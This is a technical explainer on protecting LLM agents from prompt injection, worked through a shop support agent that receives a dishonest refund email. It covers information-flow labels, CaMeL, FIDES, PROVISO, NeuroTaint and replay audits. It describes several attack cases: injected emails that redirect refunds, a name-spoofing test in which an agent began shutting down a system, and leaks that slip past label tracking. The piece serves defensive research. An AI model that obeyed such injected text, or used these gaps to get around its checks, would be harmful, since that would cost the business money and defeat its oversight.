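| What the shop receives | What it establishes | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|
| A task's ID | Which piece of work the message concerns | Permission to read or change the task |
| A card with a valid signature | Nobody has altered the card since somebody signed it | A reason to trust the signer |
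| The task status `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The task is waiting for a credential or an approval | Permission for any operation |
| A credential supplied during that pause | Permission for what the agent asked to do | Permission for later messages in the same task |

If the courier's agent is working for a third company's agent, a request for authorisation can pass along the chain, but the credential itself should go directly to the agent that needs it. Any agent that relays the credential could read and reuse it.

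Agent cards can also carry prompt injections. The receiving model may read a card's descriptions and example prompts, so an attacker can put instructions there. A valid signature doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can sign their own card.

### A name is not an identity

People and agents also have display names, which are easy to copy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names but keep the same user ID. A tester took the agent owner's name, "Chris", and asked for privileged actions. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. When the tester opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation and began preparing to shut down the system.

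The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions, so that it is available in every channel. That would help, but it would still depend on the model comparing the IDs each time. The shop's code can compare them before the model reads the message and give the session only the permissions of the verified account. An email signed "Refunds Manager", or a message from an agent with that name, would then carry no more authority than any other message from the same sender.

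## Tracking the origin of data while the agent runs

Comparing account IDs establishes who sent a message. The agent then mixes that message with order records, saved notes and the staff member's request, so when it proposes a refund, nothing in the call shows where the account number came from. Information-flow control labels each value with its origin and applies fixed rules about which labels may reach which sinks.

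### Rules from the 1970s

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out rules for protecting secrets. Every piece of data has a security class, and the order of the classes determines where data may flow. When a program combines several inputs, the result gets the lowest class that all of them may flow into, so a report based on one secret file and one public file is secret.

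Kenneth Biba extended the idea from secrecy to trustworthiness in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He was concerned partly with indirect attacks, in which a program does damage because it used false data or code from somebody else. He compared them to poison hidden in food. Preventing them requires knowing where data came from and how it reached the program.

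For trustworthiness, the simplest set has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The order is $T \sqsubseteq U$, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. If $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of two labels, a value $v$ computed from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the label

$$\ell(v) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n).$$

A sink accepts a call only if each argument $v_i$ satisfies

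$$\ell(v_i) \sqsubseteq p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the least trusted label that the sink's policy allows for that argument. Suppose the shop requires T for both the amount and the recipient of a refund, trusts its own database, and labels every email U:

| Value | Where it comes from | Label | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | Price minus earlier refunds, both from the database | T | Accepts |
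| 2,000 euros | The email | U | Rejects |
| 40 euros | The smaller of the email's amount and the database price | U | Rejects |
| ACC-2210 | The payment records | T | Accepts |
| ACC-7731 | The email | U | Rejects |

The third row is a mistake in practice, because that amount can never exceed the price of the order. The label records only where the value came from, not whether it is safe. To use the value, the shop needs an endorsement, a deliberate step that raises a value's trust level after a check. Setting FlowGuard's `sanitized` attribute to true was an endorsement.

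The result of a database lookup also inherits the label of whatever selected the record. If the order number came from the email, the attacker chose which price the database returned, so that price is untrusted too.

Untrusted data can also affect an action through a condition. If a program refunds 40 euros only when the email reports damage, the amount is trusted, but the email determines whether the program pays it. Denning calls this an implicit flow and requires the condition's label to be acceptable for every value the branches could change.

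### How one email blocks the whole task

These rules work when software can see which inputs produced a value, but it can't see this for a model's output. The safe label for the output $a_t$ at step $t$ is therefore the least trusted label in the whole context $H_t$:

$$\ell(a_t) = \bigsqcup_{x \in H_t} \ell(x).$$

The context only grows, so once the label has dropped to U it stays there. Biba's low-water mark policy similarly lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. After the support agent reads one customer email, the refund tool has to reject even a correct refund of 40 euros to ACC-2210, because the call came from a model that had read the email.

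In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured how this over-tainting affects task completion on AgentDojo. When they added labels to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and blocked consequential calls from tainted contexts, the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 42%, averaged over the benchmark's four kinds of work. PACE's path check had a similar problem.

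Finer labels would be possible if software could determine which parts of the context influenced an output. NeuroTaint, covered in the next section, attempts this. The designs below avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context.

### A planner that never reads the email

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, an arrangement known as the Dual LLM pattern. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In the shop, a version of this could work as follows:

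1. The planner reads the staff member's request to deal with the complaint and asks for the email.
2. Ordinary software fetches the email, stores it in a variable called `EMAIL_1`, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model why the customer is complaining and supplies four permitted answers: damaged, late, wrong item or other.
4. The software checks that the reply is one of the four and passes it to the planner.
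5. The planner looks up order A1042 and requests a refund, using the price and account from the database.

The email may still take over the quarantined model, but it can only make the model choose the wrong word out of four. When the planner needs to pass on longer text, such as a summary for staff, it refers to the variable by name, and the software inserts the contents without showing them to the planner.

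### How much a short answer can carry

An answer with $k$ possible values conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits of an attacker's influence. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among the four complaint categories carries at most two. If the shop's account numbers have four digits after the prefix, there are 10,000 of them, so an account number carries at most about 13.3 bits, while free text has no useful limit.

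Repeated questions add up. If the planner asks $m$ questions with $k_1, \dots, k_m$ possible answers, the total influence is at most

$$\log_2 k_1 + \log_2 k_2 + \dots + \log_2 k_m.$$

Fourteen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 16,384 cases, enough to identify any four-digit account number. A planner that asked about each digit in turn could rebuild ACC-7731 from answers that each looked harmless. The shop should limit the number of questions per email and never assemble a payment detail from the answers.

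Even one bit can cost the shop money if it determines whether the agent pays a refund. A customer who falsely reports damage needs only the answer "damaged" to get 40 euros. The number of bits limits how precisely an attacker can steer the agent, but the possible loss depends on what the shop does in response to each answer.

### CaMeL: write the program first

The Dual LLM pattern protects the planner's choice of tools but not the values that pass through the variables. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to refund order A1042 to the account the customer names in the email. The planner follows the instruction and passes a variable's value, account ACC-7731, to the refund tool.

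CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, closes this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how. The planner converts the user's request into a program before any untrusted data arrives. For the refund, it might write:

```python
email = get_email(customer=58)
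account = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which account should receive the refund?",
    email, output=AccountNumber)
order = look_up_order("A1042")
issue_refund(order.id, order.price, account)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which models already write well. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which processes one operation at a time and records which variables each new value depends on. It also tags each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant permission to act.

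Each tool has a policy, ordinary code that checks the tags before the tool runs. Fetching an email is always allowed, but issuing a refund requires a trusted account. The interpreter has recorded that `account` depends on `email`, so the policy stops the call or requires a person to approve it. If the planner had written `order.paid_from` instead, the policy would have allowed the refund without approval.

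This arrangement also improves privacy. The planner has to be a capable model, but the company that runs it never receives the customer's email. The quarantined model has an easier job, so the shop could run a small one on its own machine.

The planner has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing one. Most tool descriptions don't specify the result's format, because an ordinary agent can read the result and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add full return formats to every tool description, as CaMeL's original evaluation had done. Adding them for the shop's handful of tools is a small job that only needs doing once.

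### What CaMeL achieves and costs

According to Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That average hides large differences between models. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, list the CaMeL paper's results for two of them:

| Kind of work | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high reasoning |
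|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 963 | 1 of 963 |

These completion rates appear to come from runs with attacks in progress. Weighted by the number of runs, they average about 45% for Gemini and 76% for o4-mini, so the choice of planner matters at least as much as the design.

The policies account for much of the lost usefulness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without the policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 18 for each model when the policies were on. In the attacked runs that finished, the policies blocked every attack, but CaMeL had already resisted nearly all of them without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker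 needed a tool that a program written for the user's task would never call. A high score on this benchmark therefore comes partly from planning before reading and is weaker evidence that the label rules work.

The extra model also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared defences running GPT-4o and found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends ordinary parsers for structured data and caching for repeated work. Together they reduced token use and delay by up to half in internal tests. The shop could use a parser to extract order numbers from emails, since the numbers follow a fixed pattern.

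The overhead is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tried the approach on 17 such tasks, and output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. The paper attributes much of this to long plans, because the planner has to cover every screen that might appear. The defended agent also had up to five attempts at each task, which probably explains part of the increase.

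### FIDES: hide only what would lower trust

The planner in FIDES, a design proposed by Costa and colleagues, works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. It chooses the next call after receiving the last result, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. The labels determine what the planner receives.

Each label has a trust part and a secrecy part. The secrecy part can list the people who may read a value, and when two values are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If customer 58 and the staff may read one order, and customer 61 and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a summary of both. A policy on outgoing mail can then stop the agent from sending that summary to customer 58.

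When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. If showing a field would lower the context's trust, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name. The other fields stay visible. For an email, the planner might see a verified sender address and a date but not the subject or body.

The planner can use a hidden field by inspecting it, which brings the text into its context and lowers the label from then on. It can also ask a quarantined model a question and specify the form of the answer. FIDES adds that form to the label, so an answer might be labeled "untrusted, yes or no". The shop could then write a policy that lets an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a refund but not untrusted free text. This amounts to endorsement based on how many bits an answer can carry.

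Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking gives a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly into a public place. The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent refunds most customers at once but delays refunds to those staff have marked as suspected fraudsters. A customer who waits three days can guess that they were marked, without receiving any secret text. Blocking such inferences would essentially mean forbidding every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

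In their tests with GPT-4o, FIDES recovered some of the work that over-tainting had blocked:

| Kind of work | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel was the exception because many of its tools could safely work with untrusted data, so hiding the data only made the tasks harder. GPT-4o often confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably do better.

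Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, after the researchers discounted cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the policies deliberately allowed. The labels made attacks easier to block than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an organization deploying an agent has to decide which fields to distrust before anyone attacks them. They also left restricted answers out of these tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how safely an agent can act on untrusted yes-or-no answers.

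### Six ways to arrange an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* includes these ideas in a set of six patterns. The patterns follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent built for arbitrary tasks can meet this standard with current kinds of model, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

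| Pattern | How the support agent would use it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to the last order, and never sees the result | Trigger one of the fixed actions |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the email | Change the text or values inside those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, which other software or another model combines | Give a false answer about the attacker's own email |
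| Dual LLM | The planner handles the email only as a named variable | Put a false value in the variable |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The agent turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before writing the answer | Influence the query |

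CaMeL is the paper's example of the code-then-execute pattern. It adds tracking and policies to limit what false values can do. FIDES appeared at about the same time and is closest to the Dual LLM pattern, although its planner can choose to read a hidden field, with a resulting loss of trust.

The shop can use different patterns for different tasks. A public chatbot could be an action selector, since most customers want one of a few things. The staff agent needs more freedom and could write programs. For a weekly count of complaints by product, map-reduce prevents one dishonest email from changing how the agent reads the others.

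### When the email determines the work

A request such as "do whatever this customer needs" doesn't contain enough information for a plan. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of tool calls would work regardless of what the tools returned. No such sequence existed for about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Customer support tasks are probably more like the banking tasks.

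The usual reply is to prepare the branches in advance. The planner's program could include branches for a refund, a replacement, an apology or a transfer to staff, and the quarantined model would pick one. This handles most complaints, and the rest go to a person. An agent can also sometimes decide from trusted fields alone. In one banking task, FIDES changed the user's password because a transaction was unusually large, without reading the untrusted description beside it.

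The list of branches has to stay short, as a case from Garby and colleagues shows. An AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could turn any instruction in the file into the matching tool call. Although the program was based on a trusted request, the file's contents could trigger any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

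### Errors in the tracking itself

A policy can only act on the labels it receives, and a tracking system can assign them wrongly. Garby and colleagues found several such errors in CaMeL. One of them involves implicit flows. Adapted to the shop, where only staff may see a customer's fraud mark, it looks like this:

```python
clear = True
marked = True
if customer.fraud_mark:
    clear = False
if clear:
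    marked = False
if marked:
    send_reply("We are checking your order.")
```

For a marked customer, the program sets `clear` to false, and CaMeL labels that variable secret. The program then skips the line that would change `marked`, so `marked` keeps its public label, and the policy lets the reply go out. Customers without a mark receive no reply, so a customer can learn the secret from whether one arrives, even though CaMeL correctly labelled every line that ran. Denning warned in 1976 that skipped branches can leak information this way.

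Someone who can only send emails would struggle to exploit this, because the planner writes the program before reading any emails. Another error is more worrying for the shop. When a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the whole text became trusted, which in effect endorsed the value without a check.

CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, using a loop outside the interpreter that tracks data. Whether a policy stopped a run can depend on a secret, so each rerun can leak another bit. These leaks add up, as the answers from a quarantined model do.

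Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. They give a machine-checked proof that secrets cannot affect the public results of programs written in it, except through whether a program finishes. Agents written in LLMbda also avoid the problem with reruns, because the planner first tests its program on invented data until it works. The error messages therefore contain nothing from real emails.

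TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, instead checks a program before running it. It uses Scala, a programming language whose type system can establish that code has no side effects. Only such code may process private data, so a program that reads a secret and sends it somewhere in the same step never starts. Among the four AgentDojo suites, TACIT did much better than CaMeL on travel with Gemini and much worse on office work with o4-mini.

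### The work of writing policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. It also warns that people who constantly have to approve actions get tired and start approving everything. Willison, who otherwise welcomes the design, says he still struggles with access policies after two decades of working on application security.

A business can reduce this burden by having its developer write the policies once for each tool. The shop needs only a few. A refund's amount and account must come from the database, and a reply must go to the address on the order. Other staff would then never see the policies, though someone would still have to label each new source correctly.

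The choice of policy affects how much work the agent can do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, using the benchmark's own GPT-4o agent and built-in defence. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the policy from FIDES, which blocks consequential calls from any context containing untrusted text. It completed 62.5% under a policy based on data provenance, and 83.7% with the built-in defence alone. The agent apparently lacked FIDES's hidden variables, so 33.2% isn't a fair result for FIDES as a whole. Still, the comparison suggests that judging individual values preserves more useful work than judging the whole context.

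### False text in a field that allows it

Some fields have to accept untrusted text. A staff summary of a complaint depends on the email, so a policy requiring trusted text there would block every summary. Costa and colleagues note that instructions in an email could lead the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The planner would then send it to the right person without breaking a rule.

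The attacks that remain in these studies are mostly of this kind. TACIT's only failure in 1,926 attacked runs involved a planted review that recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. In other failures, the agent's task was to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues found the same two kinds of case across four separate systems and regard them as the limit of what information-flow control can do.

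The refund limit described earlier helps here because it depends on what a call does, not on where its values came from. For the staff summary, the best available protection is to show the email's text as a quotation from the customer.

### Who may endorse a value

An agent needs endorsement to do any job that legitimately acts on an email, but too much endorsement leaves the labels protecting nothing. Garby and colleagues tested this trade-off with RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda whose planner can add endorsements to its own program. On the banking tasks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with the model Qwen3.7-plus, compared with 30 when the researchers removed its ability to endorse.

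Across three models, attacks on RANDORI with endorsement succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to make a payment specified in a file, and the planner had endorsed the file's contents. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI also completed twice as many banking runs as CaMeL did with its policies on. That comparison is somewhat tilted in RANDORI's favor, since RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can bypass them through endorsement.

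Two features of LLMbda limit the damage. The planner writes its endorsements before it reads any untrusted data, so text in an email cannot cause it to add one. Endorsing a value also leaves its secrecy label unchanged, and Garby and colleagues prove that endorsements cannot leak secrets. But the basic design does not stop a planner from endorsing everything.

The shop can avoid this risk by letting only its own code endorse data. One function could endorse an amount from an email only if it is positive and no higher than the order's price. Another could endorse a complaint category only if it is on the list, and neither would endorse an account number.

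### Learning the rule from examples

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to use the origin of data without writing a policy for every tool. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice states the amount but also contains an instruction to send the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but it must take the recipient from the user. More generally, trusted sources must authorise the operation and its target, while untrusted sources may also supply the remaining details.

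PROVISO is a small neural network rather than a fixed rule. It receives the user's request, the outside material, the agent's proposed action and an alternative action. Each piece of text is labeled with its role, so the network treats the same sentence differently in a request and in an invoice. It has learned from past outcomes to estimate how safe and useful each action would be, and it picks the better one. The alternative may be a refusal or another way of completing the task, such as paying account B, whereas a filter that can only block actions would leave the invoice unpaid.

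On AgentDojo, with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, 0.28% of attacks succeeded against PROVISO. The agent completed 87.6% of tasks when nobody attacked and 85.4% during attacks. With SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, it completed 88.7% and 83.4%, but 3.46% of attacks succeeded. Yan and colleagues didn't include CaMeL or FIDES in the comparison. PROVISO's completion rates are higher than CaMeL's and FIDES's in the tests above, though the models differ.

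PROVISO gives no guarantee, because its decision is an estimate. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to it, and such attacks defeated most of the learned defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Yan and colleagues also trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark, so the shop would need its own set of cases with known outcomes. On AgentDojo, PROVISO received the outside text mixed with the agent's two candidate courses of action, so that test is weak evidence about whether marking sources separately helps.

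PROVISO compares two ways of completing a task by first running both in a copy of the environment, so the shop would need a test version of its payment service to try out each refund. PROVISO's general rule would also be too loose for refunds, where even the amount should come from the database, not the customer's email.

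## Reconstructing influence that labels miss

A label stays attached to a value as long as ordinary software moves that value. If the shop's code copies an account number from an email into a refund call, it can copy the label too. But a language model writes new text without recording which words in its context it used, so the code can't tell which labels to copy to that text.

CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. Many agents still read emails directly, and for those an auditor can try to work out afterwards what influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that does this from the log of a run. For each sink call, it looks for untrusted sources that influenced the call and the route the influence took.

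### Three kinds of flow

In explicit content propagation, content from the source reaches the sink's arguments, perhaps in different words. Suppose the dishonest email contains the sentence "your boss already agreed to pay me 2,000 euros", and the agent writes in its summary for staff that management has approved a goodwill payment of two thousand. Searching the summary for the email's wording or for "2,000" would find nothing.

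In implicit control influence, the source changes what the agent does, but none of the source's content appears in the arguments. Suppose the shop requires a photo before refunding a damaged parcel, and an email claims that this rule no longer applies. The agent skips the photo and refunds 40 euros to ACC-2210 for order A1042. The order number comes from the staff member's request and the other values come from the database, so this refund would pass every limit on amount and account described so far.

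In asynchronous provenance reuse, stored memory or a change of session separates the source from the sink. For example, when customer 58 returns a kettle three weeks after the false note about them was written, the trail goes back only to the notes store unless somebody saved a label with the note. A delayed flow still affects the sink through content or a decision, so it needs the same tests as an immediate one.

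Implicit influence is the hardest kind to define, because there is no text to point to. Cai and colleagues define it by a comparison. Let $\Pi$ be the run that happened, with a source at step $i$ and a sink call at a later step $j$. Let $\Pi'$ be the same run with the source's result replaced by neutral text. The source had implicit influence if none of its content appears in the sink's arguments and

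$$\text{tool}_j \notin \Pi' \quad \text{or} \quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'} \neq \text{args}_j^{\Pi}.$$

In other words, without the source, the agent would not have made the call or would have made it with different arguments.

### How NeuroTaint follows the trail

NeuroTaint starts with a policy file that lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. It then works as follows:

1. **Build a graph.** As the agent runs, NeuroTaint adds a node for each source, memory operation and sink call. The edges carry labels that state where data came from.
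2. **Keep the labels.** When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it under the key `_nt_taint`. It also saves the whole graph at the end of the session. Retrieving the note later restores its labels but doesn't raise an alarm, because no sink is involved yet.
3. **Look for a marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to the text that a source returns. If the string turns up in a sink's arguments, the agent copied that text.
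4. **Measure overlapping text.** This test catches an address or a phrase that the model copied while dropping the rest.
5. **Compare meanings.** A small model turns the source and the argument into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and NeuroTaint measures how similar the lists are. This can catch a paraphrase.
6. **Compare fragments.** One planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long web page, so NeuroTaint also splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately.
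7. **Remove the source.** If all four content tests fail, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found". A model then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call.

For files, *Agent-Warden* (2026) keeps similar markers inside the operating system, so an auditor can trace influence after the program that wrote a file has ended. The markers last only as long as the system's in-memory record of the file, so a restart would presumably erase them.

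The overlap test uses the formula

$$\sigma = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(d_{\text{src}}, d_{\text{sink}})|}{\min(|d_{\text{src}}|, |d_{\text{sink}}|)},$$

where $d_{\text{src}}$ is the source text, $d_{\text{sink}}$ is the argument, and LCS is the longest sequence that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 0.15 normally counts as a match. Cai and colleagues set the threshold this low because arguments tend to be short, so even a small overlap is informative.

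Partial overlap between account numbers can be misleading. If the formula counts characters, the correct account ACC-2210 shares five of its eight characters ("ACC-" and a 1) with the thief's ACC-7731, for a score of 0.625. The test would then wrongly trace the correct number to the email, though it came from the database. The shop should compare account numbers as whole values.

The marker changes what the agent reads, so a stray code could end up in a reply to a customer. The test also can't work on logs from before the shop installed NeuroTaint.

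Removing one source at a time can also miss a cause. If two emails contain the same false claim about photos, the agent would still skip the photo when either email is removed, because the other remains. The test could then wrongly indicate that neither email influenced the agent.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels this kind of influence, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks, and data from the source influences the sink in half of them. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority verdict.

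NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, and 187 of those flags were correct. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 0.921. Its recall, the share of the 200 real flows that it found, was 0.935. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ so that a detector needs both to score well:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.928.$$

FIDES scored 0.522, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. A detector that flagged every scenario would have scored 0.667, so FIDES was an easy baseline to beat here.

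| How the source reached the sink | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | FIDES found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Another session or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| A source marked as trusted or not marked at all | 10 | 10 | 1 |
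| Borderline changes of meaning | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved repeated rewording, which gradually weakened the similarity to the original. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the sink's text merely shared a topic with the source, but only two of the other 186 scenarios without propagation. The shop's correspondence would be full of shared topics, since a reply about a damaged kettle resembles the complaint about it.

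### Reasons to discount the scores

The comparison with FIDES is uneven because FIDES is designed to stop forbidden flows during a run, but here it was used as a detector that treated a path from source to sink as a sign of influence. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of how it was connected to them, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks built by other researchers. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not influence, so the scores don't show which system traces influence better.

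NeuroTaint's settings may also have improved its results. Cai and colleagues raised the threshold for similar meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If that term refers to the scenarios without propagation, the settings depended partly on the right answer, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

Benchmarks with planted faults can also contain accidental clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark with one error inserted into each run of a text-game agent. A simple word-counting classifier that processed each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 runs. TaintBench also uses templates, so it would benefit from a similar check.

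TaintBench also counts a scenario as positive if its template is meant to produce influence, even if the agent ignored the planted text. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, probably in large part because the model often resisted the planted text, so there was no influence to detect. The labels would be even less accurate for current models.

Real flows may also be much rarer than in TaintBench. Text from an email should almost never reach the shop's report scripts. If it reached 100 scripts in a batch of 10,000, a detector with NeuroTaint's error rates would find about 94 of them but also flag about 790 harmless ones.

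### Running the agent again

NeuroTaint's last test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. The model also outputs a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn against reading as a calibrated probability. Predictions about long runs are often wrong. Xu and Gao found that three capable models, reading the text-game runs without special training, identified the faulty step only 56% to 59% of the time. Judging the effect of one known source is easier, but a shop should have better evidence before it blames a particular email.

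Rerunning an agent can provide evidence of which step caused an outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction and issues a refund. The step that calls the refund tool usually just carries out an earlier decision. To find that decision, Shah's program keeps everything before a given step unchanged, has the model choose again at that step, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times for each step, then identifies the cause as the last step where choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

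Some failures need two wrong steps, and testing each step separately would give both full blame. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which divide responsibility by averaging a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an invented case where two steps caused a failure together, they received 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split. Shah has validated the program only on small artificial cases with known answers. It doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so the shop would need a copy of its payment service that doesn't move money.

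Rerunning an agent also requires restoring the exact conditions of the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this on 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. For each state, five restored copies behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An auditor should therefore check that a rerun with nothing changed reproduces the original, as well as checking that reruns agree with each other.

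A similar test can run before an agent acts. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat each step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any instructions in it, and block a tool call if the agent no longer makes it after the rewrite. An agent with AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens as an undefended one. AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. *AgentSentry* (2026) also repeats steps without causing side effects, hiding the user's request in some repetitions and cleaning the tool's output in others.

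### An honest complaint also causes a refund

Under the definition above, an honest customer's email also influences the agent, because there would be no refund without the complaint. Removing the email shows that it mattered, but not whether it mattered because it reported a damaged parcel or because it made a false claim about the shop's rules.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured this confusion in 24 matched cases. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice. Alice's account number appears either in the request or in the result of a legitimate lookup, and the payment is the same both times. They scored each case by comparing how strongly the user's request and the outside text supported the action. Moving the account number to the lookup made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved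 the score further than replacing Alice with a recipient the user had not chosen.

They also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were difficult by design, but the results show that a test of influence can't replace a record of what the user authorised.

A model may not reliably distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) changed only the authority of a statement's source in 450 tasks. The trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent gave a statement less weight just because the context marked its source as untrusted.

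Cai and colleagues assess harm separately, in a second review where a model examined NeuroTaint's 203 flags and decided which actions to block. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. However, its input included each scenario's identifier and flow family, which may have revealed some answers.

### What the log must contain

An audit can only use what the agent's software recorded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, set out what an auditor needs to know about tool calls and memory. For the shop, their recommendations come to roughly this:

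| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, its argument format, each argument and its source, the result, and the later steps that used the result |
| Saving a note | The time, the agent that wrote it, the original source, any change such as summarising, and later edits |
| Retrieving a note | The search, the notes it returned, their original sources, whether they were still valid, and what the agent did with them |

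Some entries in such a log are more reliable than others. The shop's software can record directly that the agent read an email and later called the refund tool. The claim that the email caused the refund is an inference, which needs a test such as replay. The agent's statement that it paid because the parcel was damaged is even less reliable.

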